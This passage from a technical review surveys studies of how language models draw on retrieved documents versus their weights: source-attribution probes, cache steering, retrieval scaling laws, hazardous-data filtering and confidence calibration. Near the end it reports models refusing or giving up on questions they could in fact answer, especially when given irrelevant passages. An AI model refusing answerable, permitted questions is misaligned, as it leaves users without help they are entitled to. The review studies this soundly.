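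*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) avoided conflicts by making only one source available at a time. Its dataset, AttriWiki, starts from Wikipedia passages. For each passage, a program picks up to three names and uses three kinds of prompt to test whether the model can produce each name without the passage. A name counts as known if the model produces it even once.

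Suppose a passage about a bridge names the architect. If the model can produce the name without the passage, the program removes the name, so the answer has to come from the model's weights. If it can't, the program leaves the name in, so the answer has to come from the passage. The program then removes some other name, because otherwise a gap in the text would reveal the source of the answer. The passage ends with a cue such as "The architect is called", which the model completes. This method produced between 24,000 and 28,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

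The main probe combines the hidden states h_ℓ from all layers into a weighted average and turns the result into a probability that the answer came from the weights:

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ

p = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Training sets the layer weights α_ℓ, the vector w and the number b, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. Brink and colleagues scored the probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two sources. Random guessing scores about 0.5. This probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 using the first token of the model's response, and a slightly more complex version scored 0.95 to 0.96 using the last token of the name.

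Classifiers that saw only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.67. The wording therefore contained some information about the source, probably because famous and obscure names tend to appear in different kinds of passages, but the hidden states contained much more.

The probe also worked on datasets it had not seen in training. It was right on 92 to nearly 100 percent of SQuAD questions that the models could answer only from the accompanying passages, and on 96 to nearly 100 percent of questions from WebQuestions, which has no passages. But a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would also get both datasets right, so Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92 percent of the answers to the weights.

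In a harder test, the right answer appeared in an irrelevant passage. The main probe's score fell to 0.72, and the more complex probe's to 0.54, close to chance. Both had evidently learned, to different degrees, to treat the answer's presence in the text as a sign that the model had taken it from there. On a set of conflicts built from PARAREL, the main probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on conflicts.

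When both the passage and the weights contained the answer, the probe attributed 87 percent of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe detects more than whether the model knows the fact. But nobody knows the true source in these cases, so the 87 percent can't be checked. A probe that detected only whether the passage contained a relevant answer, not whether the model used it, would give much the same result.

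Answers from the wrong source were more often incorrect. When the answer was in the model's weights and the passage was irrelevant, answers the probe attributed to the passage had an error rate up to about 70 percent higher than the others. When only the passage held the answer, answers the probe attributed to the weights had an error rate about 30 percent higher. These are relative increases, so a 70 percent increase would raise an error rate from 20 percent to 34 percent. Many answers from the right source were also wrong, so a probe for the source can't replace checking the answer.

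Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied cases where the model might have learned the document itself in training. They ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia passage in the context and measured how far the passage shifted the hidden states in particular directions. A classifier used these shifts to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen passage from the training data above one from outside it. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text.

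This shows that a document the model has seen before affects its internal states differently from a new one. It doesn't show whether the model answered from that document or from memory, as Yu and colleagues stress. The familiar passages also dated from before March 2017 and the new ones from after February 2018, so the classifier may have responded partly to the age of the subject matter. Choosing new passages on similar topics made little difference to the results, but the signal disappeared on another benchmark, MIMIR. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's mix of subject areas.

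### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user can simply ask an assistant whether it took an answer from the document or already knew it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply. They used 155 simple facts and four open models, two from the OLMo family and two from the Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to say whether the source of its answer was "context" or "knowledge". The instructions told it to use a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it knew. For the capital of France, the expected results were:

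| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers kept only the runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, so each experiment had a known starting point. These runs made up at least 92 percent of the total in almost every condition.

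When asked for the source of its answer, a model might reread the document, check the answer against its own knowledge, or use traces left in the key-value cache when it answered. To test for rereading, Afendulev and colleagues changed the document after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. In one test, the model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". They then deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant sentence, leaving the entries for the question and answer unchanged. The model still reported "context". In another test, the model answered "Paris" from memory, and they then gave it a document that said the capital was Paris. It still reported "knowledge". These changes didn't alter any report in the four models, although the models could quote a replacement document when asked.

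In the next experiment, the researchers changed the cached entries for the question and answer but not the document. For example, two runs both answered "Paris", one with a document saying that Paris is the capital of France and the other with a document about snow. Before asking about the source, the researchers copied the question-and-answer entries from the first run into the second. The second run then reported "context", although its document was about snow. Copying in the other direction made the first run report "knowledge", although its document contained the answer. In all four models, every eligible report changed to match the run that supplied the entries.

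Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document changed none of the reports, so copying alone did not cause the changes. The question and answer were also worded identically in both runs, so the model can't have based its report only on whether "Paris" agreed with its knowledge. The report depended on a trace in the cache. Copying only the question's entries often changed the reports too, but in one condition it changed just 14 percent of them in the larger Qwen model.

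To find out what in the cache mattered, Afendulev and colleagues compared the cached values after supporting documents with those after irrelevant ones. They used the average difference as a steering vector for each layer, with separate vectors for the question and the answer. They calculated the vectors from some kinds of facts, such as capitals, and tested them on others, such as painters. In the two smaller models, adding or subtracting the vectors at three times their normal strength reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports. Random vectors of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent.

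A further test showed that these directions carried nearly all of the effect. The researchers copied the full question-and-answer entries from one run to another but reset the parts of the keys and values that lay along the identified directions. Only 1.1 percent of reports changed in the OLMo model and none in the Qwen model. When they copied only those parts, 97.9 percent changed in OLMo and 100 percent in Qwen.

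The same vectors could also change the answer when the researchers applied them while the model was still answering. When the document contained the false answer "Tokyo" and the model was told to follow it, steering towards memory switched 71 percent of OLMo's answers and 51 percent of Qwen's to the true one. When the model was told to distrust the document, steering towards the document switched 85 percent of OLMo's answers and 73 percent of Qwen's to the false one. Random vectors switched about 4 percent of answers or fewer, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24 percent. The state behind the report is therefore connected to the choice of source, though these vectors changed reports far more reliably than answers.

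### Whether such reports are accurate

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model's report about itself introspective only if the report is accurate and draws on something the model registered internally before or while producing it. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer may do so only because its training taught it to write that. Models also sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have.

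The cache experiments are good evidence that source reports draw on an internal state from the time of answering, but they are much weaker evidence of how accurate the reports are. The figures of 0 and 100 percent measure how reports respond to interventions, and the researchers had already excluded runs with unexpected reports. The small number of exclusions suggests that reports are usually right in simple cases with a clear source, such as "Tokyo". But the instructions also told the model which source to use, so a model could have reported the right source by simply saying "context" whenever the document was relevant.

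The case that matters most to a user is the first row of the table, where "Paris" is in both the document and the model's weights. The model reports "context", which the researchers count as the expected report, but nobody knows whether the answer came from the document or the weights. The trace in the cache may record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. If it records only availability, the model would wrongly report "context" when "Paris" came from its weights.

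Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate whether a document was available from whether the model used it. They kept the "Tokyo" document and changed the instruction, either telling the model to follow the document or warning that it might be wrong. Answers and reports changed as expected, including in control runs with an irrelevant document, for 48 percent of the facts with the OLMo model and 78 percent with the Qwen model. In these cases, the models reported "knowledge" even though a relevant document was present, so the reports can reflect more than the document's presence. They could still reflect the instruction, and the researchers consider the question open.

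A stronger test would need cases in which neither the instruction nor the document reveals the source, such as when a model told to follow a document gives its own answer instead. A report of "knowledge" in such a case could not have come from the instruction or the mere presence of the document. The model's written reasoning would not be enough to identify the source, since Jeripity Venkata found that it often looks the same whichever source determines the answer.

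### Answers from more than one source

Probes and source reports of this kind have to assign each answer to one source, but even a one-word answer can draw on both the prompt and the weights. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave the Qwen3-8B model prompts that named a person and then asked for the name. Two groups of layers in the second half of the model did nearly all of the copying. The researchers then stopped the other words in the prompt from drawing on the name, but let the model draw on it directly when answering. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" when the prompt said only "Orwell". The prompt identified the writer, but "George" must have come from the weights.

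He and colleagues produced this mixture artificially, but it resembles what RAG did with the Hemingway title. In a longer answer, the source could change many times, so labelling the whole answer "context" or "knowledge" would be wrong. Brink and colleagues report that their probe performs poorly on natural text in which no particular name contains the answer, and suggest developing methods that assess whole sequences.

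The experiments also used much smaller models than the leading assistants of 2026, from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to Qwen models with 32 billion. Many of the documents were single sentences written for the experiments, though Afendulev and colleagues repeated their cache experiments with Wikipedia paragraphs, and 97 to 100 percent of reports followed the copied entries. None tracked a fact through several rounds of searching, with dozens of pages in the context that repeat or contradict one another.

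Each model also needs its own probe, and after further training, researchers may have to retest what the model knows and train a new probe. All of these methods require access to hidden states or the cache. Companies keep these private for the leading commercial assistants, so outside researchers can use the methods only on open models.

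## Training models with some knowledge kept out of the weights

Researchers can be sure what a model had the chance to learn only if they control its training data. When a document improves a released model's answer, outsiders can rarely tell whether the fact was new to the model, because companies seldom publish their training data. Researchers who train a model from scratch can decide whether each document goes into the training set, the search index, both or neither. However, few research groups can afford to train a model close to the size of commercial ones.

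### One body of text, two uses

Singh and colleagues used this design to study how the value of retrieval changes as a model learns more. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, using the architecture of OLMo-2, an open model family. All the text came from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They varied the amount of training text, up to 4.5 billion tokens for the smallest model and 100 billion for the 1-billion-parameter model.

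The models then answered questions from nine benchmarks on science, common sense and general facts, with and without retrieval. In the main condition, the search index contained only documents held out of the model's training. In another, it contained documents the model had been trained on. Each smaller index was a subset of the larger ones, so enlarging the index never removed a useful page. For each question, the model received five passages of about 900 tokens. The retriever that chose them had 8 billion parameters, more than any of the models that read them.

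### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. Without retrieval, Singh and colleagues used a standard form:

L(N, D) = A·(N/10⁹)^(−α) + B·(D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

L is the model's perplexity on the right answer, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term with A is the penalty for a small model, and it shrinks as N grows, at a rate set by α. The term with B is the penalty for too little training text, and it shrinks as D grows, at a rate set by β. L₀ is the perplexity that remains however large the model and its training set become.

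Retrieval then subtracts a gain that depends on R, the number of tokens in the index:

L(N, D, R) = L(N, D) − C·(N/10⁹)^(−δ)·((D/N)/10)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

C sets the overall size of the gain. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a large index adds about the same amount. η sets how soon the gain starts to grow as the index gets larger. The exponent δ describes how the gain changes with model size, and ζ how it changes with D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. When δ and ζ are positive, larger models and more heavily trained models gain less. If both were zero, retrieval would help every model equally.

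The fitted exponents vary a great deal between benchmarks. The table shows what they imply for the size of the gain, with 100 percent meaning no change:

| Benchmark | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 15% | 41% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 46% | 79% |
| CommonsenseQA | 271% | 177% |

Seven of the nine benchmarks follow the pattern of the first two rows. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA (a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning) show the opposite.

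The law predicted results for combinations of model and training length left out of the fit with an average error of 6.3 percent. A simpler law that gives every model the same gain had an error of 7.0 percent, so the extra exponents improve the predictions only modestly. The law also works poorly for models smaller than those used to fit it. When the researchers left out the 30-million-parameter model and predicted its results from the others, the error was 33 percent.

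### Most of the gain comes from a small index

When the index held one token per parameter, such as a billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, the models got a median of 91 percent of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed. Indexes up to twenty times that size added little. The fitted law underestimates the gain from the smaller index, implying about 82 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model. On every benchmark, the fitted value of η was also the highest the researchers allowed, so the experiments can't show how small an index could be and still help.

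The researchers found that many passages retrieved for fact questions were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Such a passage can still make the right answer more probable, so part of the improvement in perplexity probably comes from relevant context rather than looked-up facts. This may partly explain why such a small sample of the web is enough. Other passages did supply the answer. Asked when anyone was last on the moon, a model answered "200 years ago" without documents and 1972 with passages about the Apollo missions.

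The earlier *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) had seemed to show that retrieval keeps improving as the index grows. It found no obvious levelling off up to 1.4 trillion tokens, 70 times the size of the largest index used by Singh and colleagues. With the full index, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 64.1 to 77.0 percent on the quiz questions of TriviaQA and from 26.6 to 34.6 percent on Natural Questions. Even with less than a tenth of the index, this model beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval.

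The two results conflict less than they appear to. If the gain grows with the logarithm of the index size, every tenfold increase adds the same amount, so going from one billion tokens to twenty billion adds little, while going on to a trillion adds a noticeable amount more. A huge index may also improve accuracy on fact questions more than it improves perplexity, because an obscure fact may appear on only a few pages. However, Shao and colleagues used existing models, so they could not separate new information from text that the models had already read.

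### Text the model has already read

Singh and colleagues made that separation by comparing the two kinds of index. They split the gain from held-out documents into an access benefit, which reused training documents also provide, and a novelty premium, which only unseen documents provide:

access benefit = L(no documents) − L(reused documents)

novelty premium = L(reused documents) − L(held-out documents)

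In a hypothetical example, a model's perplexity is 3.0 without documents, 2.6 with reused documents and 2.5 with held-out ones. The access benefit is the first drop, 0.4, and the novelty premium is the further drop, 0.1, so reused documents account for 80 percent of the total gain. The experiments made this comparison for models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters and found that reused documents accounted for between 72 and 92 percent of the gain. The novelty premium was largest for models with little training per parameter and generally approached zero as training increased.

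Retrieval therefore helps largely by giving the model access to text it was already trained on. This fits the evidence that models lose much of the detail in their training text and encode some facts that they fail to output.

Web pages repeat one another, so a model may have learned from one page what a held-out page also states. The novelty premium is therefore a poor guide to how much retrieval helps with events after the knowledge cutoff. For the result of last week's election, for example, the access benefit would be close to zero, because no training document contains that result.

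In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with larger models, measuring accuracy instead of perplexity. They trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The smallest model scored 48.7 percent without documents and 60.6 percent with an index of all the available text. With an index of exactly the text the model had been trained on, it scored 58.6 percent, achieving 83 percent of the full gain.

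Such results could be inflated if the index contains the test questions. Fang and colleagues found 14.1 percent of the MMLU questions in their datasets, which are widely used for training. When they excluded every retrieved document that shared a long run of words with a question, most of the gain on MMLU remained.

### Which models gain most

Retrieval improves perplexity more for smaller and less-trained models on most benchmarks. However, it improved accuracy more for larger and more heavily trained models on all six multiple-choice benchmarks where Singh and colleagues could fit their law to the error rate.

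The measures disagree because perplexity depends only on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy depends on whether the right answer beats the alternatives. Take a question with two options and these invented probabilities:

| Model | Right option, without → with documents | Wrong option, without → with documents | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.002 → 0.008 | wrong → wrong |
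| Large | 0.020 → 0.030 | 0.025 → 0.025 | wrong → right |

The documents quadruple the small model's probability for the right answer, which greatly improves perplexity, but they also quadruple its probability for the wrong answer, so its choice doesn't change. They raise the large model's probability for the right answer by only 50%, but that is enough to change its choice.

To find where the reversal begins, Singh and colleagues used a measure that lies between the two, the Brier loss:

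Brier loss = Σ (q_j − y_j)²

Here q_j is the probability of option j, rescaled so that the options sum to 1, and y_j is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. In the example, the small model's loss stays at 0.89 and the large model's falls from 0.62 to 0.41. On five of the six benchmarks, the Brier loss and accuracy gave the same result about which models gain more, whereas perplexity matched accuracy on only one. The reversal therefore appears once the metric includes the probabilities of competing answers, even before the model picks one. One explanation is that a passage makes everything on its topic more likely for a small model, while a larger model can use the passage to distinguish between the options.

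Accuracy is the more relevant measure for a knowledge boundary, which concerns the answers a system gets right. But the accuracy results leave out the most relevant questions, those in Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where a model has to produce the fact itself. The error rate on these questions hardly varied between these small models, so the researchers could not fit a law to it.

Larger models don't always gain more from retrieved documents. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, the gain on MMLU shrank from 11.9 points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. Their smallest model was already twice the size of the largest one in the other study. Shao and colleagues found that models from the weak Pythia family stayed near chance on MMLU even with documents. The gain in accuracy may therefore rise as models become able to use a passage, then fall once they can answer most of the questions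 without it.

Another way to express the gain is by how much extra training would achieve the same result. Singh and colleagues calculated the number of training tokens that each token in the index replaces:

σ = (D_eff − D) / R

D_eff is the amount of training text that would give the same perplexity without retrieval. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens performs, with a 1-billion-token index, like one trained on 14 billion, each indexed token replaces 4 training tokens, so σ is 4. Once models had read more than about five tokens per parameter, σ was typically above 1. σ can be high even when a heavily trained model gains little from documents, because further training has almost no effect at that point and matching even a small gain would take a great deal of it. Fang and colleagues instead measured how much computation retrieval replaces, and increased model size along with the training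 text. On average, a model without documents needed 4.9 times as much computation to match one with them, but only 2.9 times as much at the largest scale.

### Models that learn to look facts up

The models described so far learned whatever they could from their training text, and retrieval supplemented what they had learned. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep particular facts out of the weights from the start. In their design, the weights store general knowledge, such as that everyone has a date and place of birth, and a database stores specific knowledge, such as that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio on August 15, 1769.

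They began by having GPT-4o mark the specific facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learned from these examples and marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each marked fact became a database entry such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio, for a total of 54.6 million entries. The training text now contained a database query at each of these facts, followed by the value that the database returns. The researchers left those values out of the training objective:

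loss = −Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}), summed over all positions t outside M

M is the set of positions that hold looked-up values. Training rewards the model for writing the query but not for predicting the value "Ajaccio", which the model can still use in what follows. When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the closest database entry and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

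The largest model, with 382 million parameters, wrote short biographies in which a reference source supported 31.9 percent of the claims. This fell to 12.8 percent when the researchers switched the database off. A model of the same design trained conventionally on the same text reached 14.0 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 34.0 percent.

That fall shows that the model relied on the database, but it is weaker evidence that the facts were missing from the weights. Comparing the model without its database to an ordinary model is a better test of that. The ordinary model scored only slightly higher, because a model of this size knows little about obscure people anyway. The difference was clearer on a test of filling in missing facts, where the model scored 38.5 percent without the database and the ordinary model scored 52.0 percent. Even so, 38.5 percent is high for a model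 meant to look such facts up. Some of the blanks may be easy to guess from the sentence, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge remains in the weights.

These systems are now known as limited-memory language models. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, describe a newer version that doesn't write its queries in words. It produces a marker where a fact should go, and its hidden state at that point serves as the query vector. The entries can be any short piece of text, which makes it possible to store facts that don't fit the form of entity, relation and value. A store built from Wikipedia had about 240 million entries, and one that also covered web pages had 2.2 billion. The table compares a version with 360 million parameters to an ordinary model trained on the same text:

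| Test | Ordinary model | Limited-memory model | Same model, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Filling in missing facts | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Supported claims in biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the model relied on retrieval for nearly every question it could answer. With the store off, it answered about half as many TriviaQA questions as the ordinary model, but did almost as well on PopQA and better on the biographies. The training method therefore kept facts out of the weights more successfully on some tests than on others. The marking may miss some mentions of a fact, and training would still reward the model for memorising those.

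The new design also depends on the model searching the store when it needs to. Forcing it to search before every answer raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so s, the chance of a search in the formula for the whole system, was too low. Most of the model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it rarely misused a correct one.

When facts are stored in a database, an operator can remove one by deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this with invented authors from TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget. After they deleted the entries for some authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never been trained on those authors, and its performance on everything else was unchanged. Methods that alter the weights usually damage related knowledge. Deletion works only for facts that stayed out of the weights, and the results with the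 database switched off suggest that the weights did contain some of them.

### Putting more facts into the weights

Developers can also try to put more knowledge into the weights. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make a model learn a given set of documents thoroughly. Training repeatedly on the same document has little effect, because the model memorises the wording but cannot use the facts. The researchers instead asked a model to propose ways of studying each document, such as making a timeline, paraphrasing the material or linking it to related subjects. The model then wrote new study texts following each proposal, and the researchers trained on those texts.

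They tested the method on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. All but the last row of the table are closed-book scores:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| Repeating the source documents | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No extra training, source document in the context | 65.9% |

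After Active Reading, the model answered as many questions correctly from its weights as the original model did when given the right document. This is partly because the original model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, made poor use of documents. A 70-billion-parameter version with that training scored 90.6 percent with the documents. The original model with documents also did better than the Active Reading model on questions about company accounts, many of which require calculation or reasoning. It scored 44.4 percent, while the Active Reading model scored 26.8 percent from its weights.

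The model learned less from the generated questions and answers than from the Active Reading texts, even though the questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts. The Active Reading texts for a document resembled one another much less than the questions and answers did, and Lin and colleagues suspect that this variety explains the result.

Learning more documents made the model worse at recalling each one. When the researchers added enough Wikipedia articles to make the collection 16 times as large, the score on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered the score by making bigger changes to the weights at each training step and mixing in much more ordinary text. With these settings, they trained a model called WikiExpert on a trillion tokens of study texts covering all of Wikipedia. It scored 23.5 percent on the full SimpleQA test, compared with 7.3 percent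 for the model it started from and 17.1 percent for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Looking facts up works far better on SimpleQA. When Fang and colleagues gave documents to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its score rose from 1.5 to 74.0 percent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different versions of the model, but the gap is wide. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is still more accurate, but they argue that a model without a search system is faster and simpler to run, and that it may be better at connecting facts it has learned.

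### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Some developers want a model never to learn certain facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether removing text on hazardous biological topics from the training data achieves this. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. A program flagged documents that contained terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, between 8 and 9 percent of the total, while another had a classifier check some of them first. Every model trained on the same number of tokens.

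The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on closed-book questions about the hazardous topics, and no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options. They did about as well on general tests. Safeguards added after training often hide knowledge that is still in the weights, and a modest amount of further training can bring it back. The filtered models resisted far more of this training than models protected only by such safeguards.

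The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models performed well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and answer from a passage. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material made the models worse at using such passages. The researchers therefore recommend combining the two, although no combination withstood every attack they tried.

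A closed-book test of a filtered model therefore measures only the knowledge in its weights. In the system formula, filtering lowers p₀, the chance of a correct answer without documents, but leaves p₁, the chance with a good document, largely unchanged. If an operator connects the model to a search engine, the system's knowledge boundary expands to include hazardous material that the retriever can find. Anyone assessing the risk has to test the model with the documents and tools it will have in use, and test it again when those change.

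How much this matters depends on what the search can reach. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine finds the information easily, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. They also see a use for the remaining ability in legitimate research on these topics. A company that keeps its weights private could leave the facts out of them and connect the model to a restricted database only for trusted users.

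## Asking the model whether it knows

A retrieval system relies on an estimate of its knowledge boundary each time it answers, searches or declines. If the estimate is too high, the system answers from memory and gets facts wrong. If it is too low, the system looks up facts it could have recalled, or refuses questions it could have answered. Documents complicate the estimate because they change what the system can answer and how confident it is.

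### Three ways to measure confidence

Researchers can ask a model whether it can answer a question before it tries, or show it its own answer afterwards and ask whether that answer is correct. This differs from asking where the answer came from, since a model can identify its source correctly and still get the fact wrong. Declining to answer is also a judgement about whether the model knows, though results on AA-Omniscience show that models differ widely in how readily they guess.

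The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Suppose a model answers 16 times who the President of Peru is, giving one name 12 times, another 3 times and a third once. The simplest measure is the share of the most common answer, here 12/16 = 0.75. Another uses entropy, where p_i is the share of attempts that gave answer i and k is the number of different answers:

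certainty = 1 − H / log k, with H = −Σ p_i log p_i

This measure gives 0.36 for the same 16 attempts, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Both miss mistakes that the model makes consistently, as does the entropy measure that Wang and Lu used.

To check confidence against results, researchers often use the Brier score, which applies the Brier loss from the previous section to a single outcome, whether the answer was right:

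Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − o_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and o_i is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a confidence of 90 percent, the two possible results are:

- Right answer: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Wrong answer: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always reports 50 percent confidence scores 0.25. A model can get a low score without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 97 percent of the time and reports 97 percent confidence in every answer scores about 0.03. Useful documents raise accuracy, so they can improve the Brier score even if the model gets no better at making this distinction.

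### A relevant document raises the estimate

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to predict whether they could answer a question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. The models learned to estimate this share from the question alone.

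A model with 52 billion parameters estimated an 18 percent chance that it knew the answer to "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" Placing the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78 percent. The model had been trained to make these estimates only on questions without documents, so this training had not taught it that documents help. Articles also raised the average estimate for other trivia questions. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

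Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether the estimate reflects what the model knows or only how hard the question is. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data. On questions that only the first model answered correctly, its estimates averaged 46.3 percent and the second model's averaged 40.9 percent. On questions that only the second answered correctly, the first model's estimates averaged 40.8 percent and the second's averaged 47.7 percent. The estimates therefore reflected each model's own knowledge, but only slightly.

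The estimates also transferred poorly to new tasks. A model trained only on trivia had a Brier score of 0.151 on trivia and 0.431 on story completion, where it gave low estimates throughout. Training on several kinds of task reduced the story-completion score to 0.108.

### Does retrieval improve self-assessment?

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, compared judgements with and without documents. The version published in 2025 covers five models, including a GPT-4 release from early 2024. The researchers took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. In separate prompts, a model answered each question, indicated whether it could answer it, and judged its own answer. It did this first without documents and then with ten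 Wikipedia passages. The results for GPT-4, using a retriever that matches passages by meaning, were:

| Questions | Passages | Right answers | Gave up beforehand | Judged its answer right | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | none | 34.6% | 15.2% | 90.2% | 38.9% |
| Natural Questions | ten | 43.6% | 12.6% | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| TriviaQA | none | 75.8% | 8.8% | 93.0% | 76.6% |
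| TriviaQA | ten | 69.0% | 7.2% | 85.8% | 76.5% |
| HotpotQA | none | 28.6% | 54.8% | 72.4% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA | ten | 31.8% | 37.0% | 46.0% | 60.3% |

Without retrieved passages, GPT-4's judgments of its own Natural Questions answers were less accurate than if it had called every answer wrong. Adding passages reduced the gap between the share of answers it judged right and the share that were right from 56 to 23 percentage points. On TriviaQA, the passages made its answers less accurate, often because it took wrong information from them, and did not make its judgments more reliable. Ren and colleagues conclude that retrieval makes models better at perceiving their knowledge boundaries, and their GPT-4 results support this on two of the three datasets.

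Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from exact-match scoring. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4 scored 34.6 percent on Natural Questions by exact match and 48.7 percent by F1, which gives credit for partly matching words. Some of the answers that GPT-4 judged correct but the test marked wrong were probably correct.

A model can become less confident without judging its answers more accurately. With passages, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 increased its share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 16.6 to 33.4 percent, but the share it judged to be correct fell from 58.4 to 5.2 percent.

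Text in the context can also raise a model's confidence without adding information. Ren and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave up on 57.4 percent of the Natural Questions items when it had no documents. When they gave it roughly ten documents per question that ChatGPT itself had written, it gave up on only 7.4 percent, but its share of right answers hardly changed, from 33.4 to 32.2 percent. The documents contained only what the model could already produce from its weights, so the higher answer rate must have come from seeing text on the topic.

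The researchers also varied how closely the passages matched the question. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the results were:

| Ten passages | Right answers | Gave up beforehand | Judged its answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the answer | 53.6% | 15.6% | 73.0% |
| Closely related, without the answer | 21.6% | 39.2% | 62.4% |
| Loosely related, without the answer | 24.4% | 61.2% | 60.0% |
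| Random, without the answer | 34.4% | 71.4% | 54.0% |

With random passages, GPT-4 gave up on 71.4 percent of the questions, although the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. When it had to answer, it did as well as without passages, and it correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it had given up on. Closely related passages led to more wrong answers and fewer refusals than random ones. They are also more likely in practice, because a search engine that misses the answer usually still returns pages on the topic.

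### Refusing questions the model can answer

Zhou and colleagues examined this tendency to refuse using the four knowledge states described by Sun and colleagues, which depend on whether the weights and the passages hold the answer. They tested Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters, and sampled 16 answers per question. Brier scores on RGB, a dataset made for testing retrieval systems, were:

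| Measure of confidence | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers, English | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| Share of most common answer, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Confidence stated with the answer, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
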